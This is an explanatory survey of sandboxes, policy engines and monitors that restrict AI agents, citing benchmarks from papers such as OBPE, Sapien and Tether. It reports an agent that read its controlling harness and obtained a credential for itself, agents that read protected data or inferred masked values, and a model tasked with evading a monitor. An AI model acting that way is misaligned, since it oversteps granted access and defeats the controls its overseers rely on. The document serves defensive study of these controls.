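By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, according to Anthropic's documentation as of May 2026. The agent can read any stored keys unless the user blocks the folders that hold them, so the network rules have to stop the keys from being sent out. The sandbox covers commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it, although an administrator can change this. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults,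 the commands would not run.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge code before approving it. Anthropic therefore gave it a virtual machine. The only host folders shared with the virtual machine are Claude's settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user can make a shared folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Login credentials stay in the host's password store. For each session, the virtual machine receives a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

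In the first version, the agent loop and the code it executed both ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic later moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that this code can reach. That is reasonable for the code, but the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, so users also depend on the host software to send each piece of code into it.

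Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers, the programs that supply extra tools to the agent, out of the virtual machine. Some of them need to work with other programs on the host, and they were hard to inspect inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and administrators decide which to allow. A tool server with access to the user's whole disk would therefore let the agent reach files outside the shared folder.

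### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell, an open-source system from NVIDIA, divides its policy into four parts. The file rules use Landlock to confine the agent to listed folders. The process rules use seccomp and an account without administrator rights to stop the agent from gaining more power over the machine. The network rules block connections to unapproved destinations. The inference rules control which model service receives the agent's requests, so an operator can also use them to switch models.

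OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network and inference rules while the agent is running. This is probably because a Linux process cannot remove a Landlock or seccomp restriction once it has one, while a program that checks connections can load a new list. If the clinic changed messaging companies, it could approve the new address without stopping the agent, but it would need a new sandbox to give the agent another folder.

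The fixed rules have a security advantage because nobody can loosen them during a job, either by mistake or because an agent persuaded them to. With the changeable rules, the clinic also has to control who can edit them. All four parts are in one text file, so a second person can review a change before it takes effect.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in online services running on Microsoft's cloud. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft explain how they rebuilt it after a year in use. The first version kept the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine. The agent could therefore read the software meant to control it, and it once used what it found there to obtain a new credential for itself.

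Microsoft split the system so that the reasoning loop and the controls run in a trusted runtime, while the model's code and tools run in a separate microVM for each agent. Within the microVM the agent can start programs and change files, but it can communicate with the runtime only through a narrow set of requests. Microsoft chose this layout to keep the harness out of the agent's reach. Anthropic arrived at the same layout because it wanted Cowork to keep responding when its virtual machine failed.

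Tools in the microVM receive a substitute for each credential. Each substitute works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A proxy outside the microVM exchanges it for a real, short-lived credential. For example, the agent cannot use a substitute issued for changing one GitHub project to change another.

The runtime also adjusts the sandbox to the person making the request, since a whole team may share one agent. Before the model starts work, the runtime decides which tools, stored memories and credentials are available. An employee with read-only access to a system therefore cannot use an administrator's permissions by asking the agent to make a change.

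Microsoft's other documents don't fully match this account. Mehta and Agarwal describe a network that blocks everything by default, but Microsoft's product documentation listed unrestricted access as the default in June 2026 and recommended a stricter mode for production use. Mehta and Agarwal also write that real credentials never enter the microVM, but Microsoft's security overview describes the handling of credentials in two different ways. In one passage, a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token, so the tool never handles it. The product may have changed between documents, but a customer would have to check its own settings before relying on either protection.

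The sandbox also doesn't determine whether a permitted action is wise. A restart command may be routine on a test machine but could shut down a service that thousands of people are using. Mehta and Agarwal's current rule lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve each change, and blocks deletions. They are building a separate check that would assess the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes could proceed without a person's approval. They describe this as the least settled part of the design.

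## How are permissions and data rules checked on each action?

A sandbox can restrict an agent to a clinic's scheduling database, but it cannot control which patients' records the agent reads there. If the agent's credential gives access to every appointment, an agent meant to look up tomorrow's patients could look up a receptionist's neighbour instead. Neither the sandbox nor the database would stop it, because it would be using an approved tool and a valid credential.

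*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that has to summarise one engineering project but holds a credential that can read many. A person with the same credential would normally open a record and choose what to take from it, but an agent can read every record the credential allows and load all the text into its context, including any instructions a stranger has hidden in the records.

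### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this kind of access ambient authority, authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens for the right person. File permissions on Unix work this way. When a program requests a file by name, the system checks which account the program is running under. The program doesn't specify which of the account's rights to use.

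That causes trouble when a program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, so a user who named the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it. The compiler's permission to write to that file was not meant for debugging output. Hardy's colleagues tried adding rules about which files a program could open. Each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the conditions eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

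In this branch of computer security, a capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, a user would give the compiler access to a debugging file instead of typing its name. A user without access to the billing file would have no access to pass on. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands. The copying command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. When a user copies a file with `cat` instead, the command line opens both files first and passes them in. `cat` still runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them for this job.

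Capabilities can also limit how access spreads. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, Alice can give Bob access to a file only if she can already reach both Bob and the file. If she might want to withdraw access later, she can give him a small forwarding program instead of the file and then switch it off.

The clinic could apply the idea by giving its agent a single-use capability to send a reminder to each patient on tomorrow's list. The agent would then be unable to message anyone else. Microsoft's substitute credentials, each valid for one tool call and one destination, come close to this. But many databases and office services accept one credential with broad access, and a clinic can't redesign them. It can instead keep the broad credential away from the agent and put a checker in front of the service.

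### One call, step by step

Millstone and colleagues propose a checker of this kind, called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It handles both the agent's call and the reply from the backend, the database or service behind the tool. The team works for Redpanda, a data company that runs a similar system, and has released a simplified prototype.

OBPE starts with the agent's identity, which the platform attaches separately from the arguments the model writes. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps, using a demonstration of Redpanda's product with investment accounts. When an agent asks for a client's holdings, the gateway works out the client from the agent's login and adds the client number itself, so the agent has no field in which to enter another client's number. In OBPE, the identity also determines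 which agent policy applies. If an agent could pass as an unregistered one, it would avoid its own restrictions and get everything the data owner allows.

Next, software called a connector translates the call into typed parts: who is asking, for what action, on which resource, with which records and fields. A request from the clinic's agent might become "list", "appointments", "date is tomorrow", "at most 50". Rules can refer only to the parts the connector exposes, so if it misses a field, no rule can protect that field. The boundary then has to deny the call, or somebody has to control it another way.

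Replies are often harder to translate than requests because few tools describe their output format. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers did so. For the rest, someone would have to write a description and keep it consistent with what the server returns.

The gate then decides whether to permit, defer or deny the call. It denies the call by default unless a rule in the data owner's policy makes it eligible. A rule in either policy can then make the result stricter. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, supplies the basic permit-or-forbid decision.

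When the gate defers a call, OBPE holds it and sends nothing to the backend until somebody outside the agent decides whether to allow it. If nobody decides before the deadline, the call is supposed to be denied. An approval covers only the exact call that the person reviewed, and it cannot override the data owner's refusal. The prototype can hold a call but cannot resume it. Redpanda's production system can resume held calls, but the paper reports no tests of it.

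OBPE can also narrow a permitted request before forwarding it, by lowering the number of records, removing fields the agent isn't allowed to change, or adding a condition to the search. If the agent asks for all of tomorrow's appointments but its policy covers only one branch of the clinic, OBPE forwards a search for tomorrow's appointments at that branch. A connector that cannot reliably join two conditions in the backend's search language must refuse the call.

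On the way back, OBPE filters the records first, then the fields, then masks sensitive text within the fields that remain. Writing ρ for the narrowed request and *B*(ρ) for the backend's reply, the agent receives, in simplified form,

Sanitize(Mask(Project(Filter(*B*(ρ))))).

"Project" keeps only the permitted fields, and "Sanitize" cleans up what surrounds the data, such as error messages. OBPE has to apply rules about records before it removes fields, because a rule may depend on a field that the agent must not see. For example, the clinic might want to leave out patients who have asked not to receive texts, without telling the agent who they are. If OBPE first removed the field that records those requests, it could not identify which patients to leave out.

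### Why the data owner sets the ceiling

The data owner writes one policy, which sets the most that any agent can get from a source. Whoever builds an agent writes a second policy, which can only lower that limit. The clinic's records manager can therefore work out the worst case from the data owner's policy alone, without reading the policy of every agent added later.

Suppose the clinic wants its reminders to greet patients by name, so the agent now needs names and phone numbers.

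| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Agent's request | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | name, time, phone, diagnosis | name, time, phone | all available | name, time, phone |
| Records | at most 100 | at most 20 | 50 | 20 |

OBPE keeps the fields that appear in both policies and takes the smallest of the three numbers, min(100, 20, 50) = 20. If the builder raised the agent's limit to 500, this request would return 50 records, and a request for 300 would return 100. Adding home addresses to the agent's policy would change nothing, because the owner's policy does not include them.

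The agent in the example may also take its 20 records for the full list. If 50 patients have appointments tomorrow, 30 of them would then get no reminder. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that agents can mistake a filtered view for a complete one, but point out that a warning about missing records could itself reveal that protected data exists.

The paper proves three things about this scheme. The order in which OBPE reads the matching rules does not affect the result. Adding a restriction never gives the agent more. And the two policies together never allow more than the owner's policy alone, or in symbols

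*T*(Π*ₛ,ₐ*) ⊆ *T*(Π*ₛ*),

where Π*ₛ* is the plan that the owner's policy produces for a call, Π*ₛ,ₐ* is the plan with the agent's policy added, and *T* is the set of exchanges that a plan allows.

Restrictions are combined by taking the overlap of two lists, the smaller of two numbers, or two conditions joined by "and". The order doesn't change the result, and adding a restriction can only narrow it. The gate similarly uses the lowest result, ranking deny below defer and defer below permit. Since the agent's policy cannot make a call eligible, the owner's policy must already have allowed any call that gets through.

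All of this depends on five groups of conditions:

- The platform sets the agent's identity, and every call and reply passes through OBPE in full.
- The policies and other inputs stay fixed during the comparison, and a call that matches no owner rule fails.
- The connector joins search conditions correctly, and OBPE enforces record limits after the data arrives.
- OBPE drops a field from a change only where leaving it out keeps the stored value as it was.
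- Any outside facts that the rules use are trustworthy, and a deferred call stays put until an authorised decision.

The proofs do not cover adding a permission within a single policy, which can widen access. They also leave out partial masks. One mask might show the last four digits of a phone number and another the area code, and neither reveals strictly less than the other. OBPE will enforce the owner's policy even if that policy is mistaken.

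The mathematics is simple, so most of the doubt is about whether its assumptions hold, and one of them failed in the paper's own experiment. The mock database mishandled the joined search conditions in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of those it searched more widely than it should have.

### What the benchmark measured

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on 71 tasks with mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The whole study had 3,621 trials across 17 combinations of model and set-up. In the main comparison, agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt and ran with and without OBPE.

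The main measure was trace failure, which the researchers identified from logs. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the backend completed a forbidden change. The table shows the share of trials with each outcome. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the last two rows.

| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
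|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt led agents to reveal less protected data in their answers but did little to stop them from reading it. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages also did little to prevent this, because it saw the messages only after the tools had run. In the tests with Sonnet, 58.6% of trials with this reviewer still had a trace failure.

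With OBPE, the share of tasks agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but safe and useful completions rose. A task could count as fulfilled even if the agent made a forbidden change to complete it. Without OBPE, agents did only 22.0% of tasks safely, whereas with it nearly everything they finished was also safe.

Some of the tasks also required things the policy was meant to stop. With OBPE, agents fulfilled none of the ten tasks it was supposed to deny or the two it was supposed to defer. They fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks whose requests or replies it narrowed, and 90.0% of the five it was supposed to let through unchanged. Five tasks are far too few to show how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

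The paper's main estimate of the gain in safe and useful completion is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 35.2. This is less than the 36.9-point difference in the table because the researchers gave each family of related tasks equal weight, and one family had 12 tasks while most had one. Judgments from GPT-5, the second judge, gave a gain of 19.1 points. With the same weighting, trace failures fell by 41.2 points, or by 40.5 without the 116 trials in which the mock database searched wrongly.

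In tests with Sonnet, adding data rules to plain permissions also prevented more trace failures. With controls only on calls and whole records, 46.7% of trials had no trace failure. Removing fields raised that to 69.4%, and masking whole fields and limiting changes raised it to 88.6%. Searching the remaining text for sensitive patterns raised it to 100%. An agent often needs only part of a record, so a rule that can only allow or refuse the whole record either exposes too much or withholds data the agent needs.

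The researchers built the tasks, mock services and policies themselves, and their employer has an interest in the result. The low failure rate therefore shows how well OBPE works when somebody has written suitable rules and an accurate connector. All four models predate Claude Fable 5.1, so newer agents might fail less often without OBPE. Still, determining from the logs what reached the model takes little judgment, and the researchers released the transcripts. In another test, on 20 tasks, a model played an attacker who adapted to each reply. It caused trace failures in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with it.

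### What agents could still infer

An agent can still work out a value that has been removed from a reply. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents inferred it from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format, in some cases while explaining why they would not disclose it.

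In another trial, the agent could not see a masked field but could still search by it, and the number of matching records revealed part of the field's contents. The logs recorded no trace failure. At the clinic, an agent that cannot see diagnoses might learn one the same way if the database lets it search by diagnosis.

A ban on searching by hidden fields would also disable legitimate rules that the data owner bases on those fields. Millstone and colleagues suggest separating the owner's search conditions from the agent's. They also suggest rounding counts, not reporting on very small groups, or limiting how many related searches an agent can make. They tested none of these, and limiting related searches would require a checker that keeps a record of earlier ones.

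### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Suppose the clinic adds a second agent that writes to pharmacies, so it has to read diagnoses and send email. A checker that looks at each call separately will allow both, even when the agent reads one patient's diagnosis and then emails it to a pharmacy that has nothing to do with that patient. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations organisations care about arise from combinations of calls that are each permitted.

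They define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path of steps it has taken so far, *s\** is the action it proposes and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have done. The output is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores *P* and Σ and answers only 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt is not a policy in this sense, because it evaluates no action.

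A rule can then require a person's approval somewhere in the path before the agent sends anything outside. Another rule can score an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the clinic rated appointment times 1 out of 4 and diagnoses 4 out of 4, an email would score 0.25 after the agent had read only appointment times, and 1 after it had read a diagnosis. The checker can keep a few running values, such as the highest rating so far, whether anyone has approved, and the number of steps, instead of rereading the whole path at every step.

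The engine combines the scores as *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*), where π*ⱼ* is the score from policy *j*. Depending on *v*, it lets the action pass, pauses the agent to give it a hint or consult a person, or blocks the action and ends the task. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give *v* = 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so several slight concerns could together stop an action that no single policy would. The formula gives a true probability only if each score is accurate and the policies fail independently. Kaptein and colleagues concede that current scores are closer to ratings of severity. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of them work for Kyvvu, which builds such an engine.

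The shared record Σ matters when agents work together. A bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. If an advisory agent passes a task to a trading agent, the task can carry that information even though each agent stays within its own permissions. Miller and Shapiro had already distinguished a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. If Alice keeps sending Bob copies of her file, he has the authority to read it even without permission.

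*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested rules about the sequence of an agent's actions in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. For example, an agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against the record of earlier ones and makes the model try again if the call breaks a rule. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. A score of 100% is expected, because Agent-C enforces the same rules that define compliance.

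Agents also completed slightly more tasks, rising from 71.8% to 75.2% with Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. But Kamath and colleagues count only tasks done within the rules, so some of that gain may come from runs that would previously have broken a rule.

### History rules in practice

Companies can now buy such checks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks each tool call against Cedar rules outside the agent's code. Standard Cedar rules depend only on the current request. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension, written in a language called Dogwood, that also records earlier events in a session. One example rule permits a money transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. Other rules can count earlier events or add up their values, so an operator could cap the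 total an agent transfers in a day.

AWS limits the history to one session, and the customer's software chooses the session's identifier. A session with a new identifier starts with an empty history, so the customer should not let the agent choose the identifier. InfoQ (2026) reports other drawbacks. The service has to store events, and checks can slow down as the log grows. Cedar's tools for proving facts about a set of rules do not work on conditions about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

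Agents also issue calls in parallel, which can break a rule that works when calls come one after another. If the clinic allows one reminder per patient and its agent sends two at once, each check may find that no reminder has gone out yet and approve the call. Millstone and colleagues would require the checker to make these decisions one at a time. Redpanda's production system has history rules, but their benchmark did not test any.

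A rule written in advance also has to suit every job an agent might do, which is difficult for a general assistant. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, and the agent could then pay anyone any amount. Sapien has a model write a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For the refund, the policy would require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only if the recipient and amount match a sender and amount in last week's transactions.

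To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any way to reach the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, Sapien's policies blocked 93 to 95% of attacks, while lists of permitted tools blocked 83 to 87%. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the attacks misused tools that the task needed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of these attacks and the lists blocked 32.4%.

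Sapien reduced the number of AgentDojo tasks that any model completed by at most five out of 97. It increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, 148 of which were spent writing the policy.

On each benchmark, more than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of content, usually text that the agent wrote into a file or message. Sapien can ask another model to judge such text, but the researchers assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

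## Who writes the rules, and how are they checked for errors?

An enforcement layer applies a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. If the clinic's policy lists "diagnosis" where its author meant "appointment time", the monitor will release diagnoses even if its code has no bugs. The protection therefore depends on who writes the policy and how they check it for mistakes.

### The possible authors

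At the clinic, the records manager is the data owner and knows which records could hurt a patient if they got out. OBPE lets the data owner set an upper limit on what any agent can get. But the manager may not know which fields a job needs. A limit set too low will block reminders, and the manager may tire of the complaints and open everything.

The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, and it can set one policy for all its machines. GitHub and Anthropic both rank the operator's rules above those of individual users in their coding agents. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, the reference for its agent Copilot, states that a managed rule blocking an operation applies to every user, whatever the other rules say. A mistake in such a rule also affects every user, and the person who wrote the rule may know little about the work it interrupts. GitHub (2026) now lets teams adapt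 some settings within limits, and lets users propose changes for review. This allows a new kind of mistake, because a team's sandbox settings replace the company's entire default, so a team that includes only the line it wants to change loses the other restrictions.

The developer who builds the agent or its tools knows best what each call does, but also wants the product to work, and so has a reason to ask for wide access. For example, Copilot's customers can set rules that block outside tool servers, but GitHub exempts its own built-in servers from those rules.

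A regulator can set the same minimum for every clinic, including those that don't want it. But regulators usually write in ordinary language. If the law requires clinics to disclose no more than necessary, somebody still has to turn that into a list of fields and a limit on records, and may do it badly.

In Sapien, a model writes a separate policy for each task, which no person would have time to do. But a model can also make mistakes just as quickly. If it reads an attacker's text while drafting, it may add rules the attacker wants, so Sapien's model sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation. A person could review every draft, but would probably tire of it, as users tire of permission requests.

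Products differ in how they combine rules from several sources. Copilot blocks an operation if any managed source blocks it, and lets one run without a prompt only if every source that lists such operations includes it. Claude Code normally uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others, but an optional mode adds the permissions from lower-ranked sources to the policy. Another source can therefore only shorten Copilot's list of operations that run without a prompt, but in this mode it can lengthen Claude Code's. Anthropic advises administrators to use the mode only if they control every source.

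### What software can check

A strict policy is a set of logical conditions, so a program called a solver can reason about all possible requests instead of trying them one at a time. Given a description of a request, the solver either finds one that fits or proves that none exists. Let *p*(*x*) mean that some rule permits request *x*, and *f*(*x*) that some rule forbids it. If a prohibition always wins and the monitor refuses anything no rule permits, then the monitor allows *x* exactly when *p*(*x*) is true and *f*(*x*) is false.

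| Possible fault | What the solver establishes | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules conflict | Some *x* satisfies both *p*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) | One rule permits reminders to tomorrow's patients, another forbids texts to anyone who has opted out, and one patient is in both groups |
| A rule never applies | No *x* meets the rule's condition | A rule covers messages sent before 8 a.m. *and* after 6 p.m. on the same day, where the author meant "or" |
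| The policy denies everything | No *x* satisfies *p*(*x*) without *f*(*x*) | Reminders may go only to patients, but another rule forbids messages to anyone outside the staff, and no patient works there |

The second and third results almost always point to a mistake. The first may not, since the clinic probably wants the opt-out to win.

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy and check that the new one allows nothing that the old one refused. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Cedar and NVIDIA's OpenShell come with formal checks of this general kind, but that these cover only single actions.

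A solver cannot check whether the rules match what the clinic intended. Suppose the policy permits sending a reminder to the phone number on a patient's record. The rule passes all three checks because it conflicts with no other rule, applies every day and lets messages through. But the number on a sixteen-year-old's record may belong to a parent, and the reminder may be for a visit that the patient wanted to keep private. Software can test for this case only after someone has thought of it.

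### Tether

An author can reduce the problem by stating the aim separately in a sentence or two and having software check that the detailed rules achieve it. Sistla and colleagues, who all work at or with Google, built Tether, a policy engine that does this for agents that run commands.

A command's text often doesn't reveal what the command will do, because it may start a program that reads files and contacts websites. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and records its system calls, while a proxy holds any outgoing request. A component called Isolate uses this record to identify which of 11 kinds of abstract action took place, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Tether makes the changes permanent, or forwards a held request, only if the policy permits every action so far.

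Every file has a label. In the paper's example, confidentiality runs from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a second scale separates trusted from untrusted data. Let σ(*r*) be the label of file *r*, and *T* the label of what the agent has read so far. The symbol ⊔ combines two labels by taking the more restrictive value on each scale. The main updates are, slightly simplified:

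- reading *r*: *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*)
- writing to *r*: σ(*r*) becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ *T*
- copying *r* to *d*: σ(*d*) becomes σ(*r*)

Each rule allows a kind of action if a condition holds and denies it otherwise. One rule allows an upload of *r* only if *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) is Public or the destination is on an approved list. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because the report now has the inventory's label. Labels follow the data through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues argue that history rules like those in AWS's Dogwood can follow the data for only a fixed number of steps.

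The researchers wrote the rule language inside Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so the monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about. They proved four properties that hold for any policy in the language:

- Adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial by an existing rule.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can get around the second.
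- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges as they were.

They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context if the agent starts without any. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen sensitive or untrusted data. These hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap. People still have to read the seven statements and decide whether they cover what matters, but that is much easier than reading 24 rules with their lists of exceptions.

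The proofs are about abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Isolate identifies those actions correctly. If Isolate misses a copy, a sensitive file keeps a Public label and the monitor will let it out. To test this part, the researchers generated random chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried them out by varied methods, and compared the results with those labels. They also told Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps it found. That test had ten tasks and left out actions that Tether isn't designed to track.

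The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks to compare Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. Auto mode was tested both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
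|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (199 of 199) | 2.3% | 100% (145 of 145) | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed two attacks but interrupted far less harmless work than Tether did, so some operators might prefer it there. On the other benchmark, Tether missed fewer attacks and interrupted less harmless work.

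The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. Tether can't yet follow data through databases or programs left running in the background, though an operator can have it block both. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena require a judgment about content that no formal monitor could make, such as whether a change to a permitted file is malicious.

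The researchers drafted Tether's policy with a language model and revised it against benchmark runs, so it may block more harmless tasks elsewhere than the 4.7% it blocked across both benchmarks. Even that rate would be a nuisance in practice. If one task in a thousand were an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless tasks for each attack.

Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files. The benchmark counts blocking these runs as an error, but the researchers think it was correct. The right view depends on what the user wanted, which can't be determined from the logs.

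### When a policy never takes effect

A correct policy does nothing if the software fails to load it. Operators often write policies in JSON, a text format in which a missing comma can make the whole file unreadable. An agent that ignores the broken file will keep running without the policy, and no unexpected refusal will prompt anyone to check.

On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for Copilot's policy files. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, a post by Convective, a consultancy that sets up such systems, quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced." Similarly, in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, a policy value with a syntax error has no effect, and the administrator has to check a log to find out, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*.

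A valid policy file can also fail to reach the agent. GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings* warns that a policy installed as a file does not restrict machines that never received it. Claude Code normally uses only one managed source, so an administrator who installs two may not realise that most of the second has no effect. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command names the source it skipped. Stronger isolation can also keep a policy from the agent. If an administrator makes Claude Cowork run entirely inside a virtual machine, the policy file on the user's computer isn't present there, and Anthropic states that Cowork sessions don't fetch the policy from its servers either.

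A validator catches only some of these failures. Convective recommends testing after every change by having the agent try forbidden actions, such as reading a blocked folder, and checking that each attempt fails. GitHub (2026) has added a diagnostic screen to one version of Copilot, where users can check whether the software has found the policy and is enforcing it.

### Failing closed, and changing rules during a run

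A system fails closed if it refuses to act when it can't apply its rules, and fails open if it acts anyway. When a system fails closed, somebody soon notices the refusal, which is also the advantage of denying access by default. An attacker also gains more from breaking a monitor that fails open, because a crash or a cut connection removes the limits.

Copilot does some of each. One setting bans bypass mode, in which the agent acts without asking. If Copilot's command-line version doesn't recognise the setting's value, it applies the ban. But on a computer that can't run the sandbox, it may ignore an instruction from the company's server to use one. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a second setting, which blocks the model and its tools whenever the sandbox is unavailable. Another optional setting makes Copilot download a fresh policy at startup instead of relying on an old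 copy. People then can't work normally without a network connection, which may be why GitHub leaves the choice to the administrator.

The same question arises when nobody has filled in a setting. GitHub (2025) fixed a fault that had let parts of a company enable Copilot features for which the company itself had set no policy. The fix turned those features off by default but left them on wherever someone had already enabled them. Since 22 October 2026, features that a company leaves unset have followed its global default policy instead, and Convective advises companies to choose that default themselves.

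Rules can also change while an agent is working. Organizations commonly prevent users and their agents from changing them by storing the policy file in a folder that only an administrator can write to, as Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes. But in Copilot, if the policy permits exceptions, a user can turn the sandbox off for the rest of a session when the agent asks to run something outside it.

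New rules do not always take effect immediately. Copilot picks up changes from the company's server within about an hour, so an agent could keep using a permission for most of an hour after the administrator withdrew it. Claude Code applies most changes to running sessions, but some take effect only after the user accepts them.

### Standards for agent identity

Rules about what an agent may do assume that the system knows which agent is making a request, and on whose behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, seeks advice on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the central question is how organisations should identify, authenticate and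 control software that acts with little supervision.

The draft concentrates on standards that large organisations already use, according to a public response titled *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* (Astral, 2026). One is OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OpenID Connect adds proof of who logged in, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify. Together, these standards could let the clinic's database verify that a request came from the reminder agent, acting for a particular receptionist.

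Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and is taking further comments on a rolling basis. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". It still describes the project as potential and its aim as practical guidelines.

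None of this binds the clinic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth 2.0, also issues voluntary standards, and its working drafts are not standards at all. But a law or a contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory. For example, the hospital that shares its schedule with the clinic could require OAuth as a condition of access.

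## What does cryptographic attestation prove?

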